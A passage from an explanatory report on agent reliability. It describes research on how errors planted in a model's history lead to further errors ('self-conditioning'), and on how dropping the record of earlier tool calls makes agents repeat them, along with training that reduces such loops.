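- With more wrong answers in a history of the same length, any further drop comes from the errors.

The scoring counts a turn as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the history gives a total of 45 that should have been 40, and the next word is worth −7, then 38 counts as correct.

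Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past mistakes self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with more errors, much as an agent trained to imitate recorded play learns to repeat the previous action.

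Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when the earlier answers were right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. The training may also have made the models less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to try to get the answer right. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy. Asking models to check their earlier work had mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context and introduced new mistakes.

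This is the clearest evidence that past errors can cause later ones, but the histories are 100 very short turns with no images. A desktop agent also can't always ignore its past, because a wrong click may have changed the file it is working on. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model too, and false notes misled it for hours, perhaps because an agent needs its notes to know what has happened, whereas a model doing the addition task could always recalculate from the words and numbers.

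Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading descriptions of failed runs. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in the shopping test WebShop and 48% in the household simulation ALFWorld resembled it. These figures are much less reliable than the main experiment's results, because nobody corrected the earlier mistakes to see whether the runs would then succeed.

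### When the record of an action disappears

Nobody appears to have repeated the planted-error test on 2026 models. In the closest later work, *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) changed an agent's history to study repetition. It counts a loop whenever the agent repeats a tool call and gets the same result. For example, an agent counting online servers searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the first one it found as visited, so it kept getting the same result.

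Here, less history led to more repetition. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarised everything beyond 4,096 tokens. The researchers also took 300 histories and removed only the record of the latest call. The agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was left in.

Shortening the history to limit accumulated errors is risky, because an agent that no longer has a record of a failed search may run it again. Showing a model only its most recent turns did reduce self-conditioning in the addition task, but each turn in that task needed only the latest total.

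Keeping the record doesn't prevent all loops, though. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, Qwen3-8B repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Newer models loop too. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. Hard tasks may lead to both loops and failures, so these figures don't show how many of the failures the loops caused.

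Chen and colleagues also trained agents to avoid loops. They used each repeated call in the agents' own runs as a bad example and the first later action that broke the loop as a good one. This cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The model also took far fewer steps, 4.67 per task instead of 15, which left it fewer chances to repeat itself. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so at least some of its loops had probably been causing it to fail tasks.

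The training used histories of only a few thousand tokens, so reducing repetition doesn't require long training sequences, at least in short tasks. No one has yet tested whether the improvement would last in a context of more than 100,000 tokens, where Google noticed the problem in Gemini.
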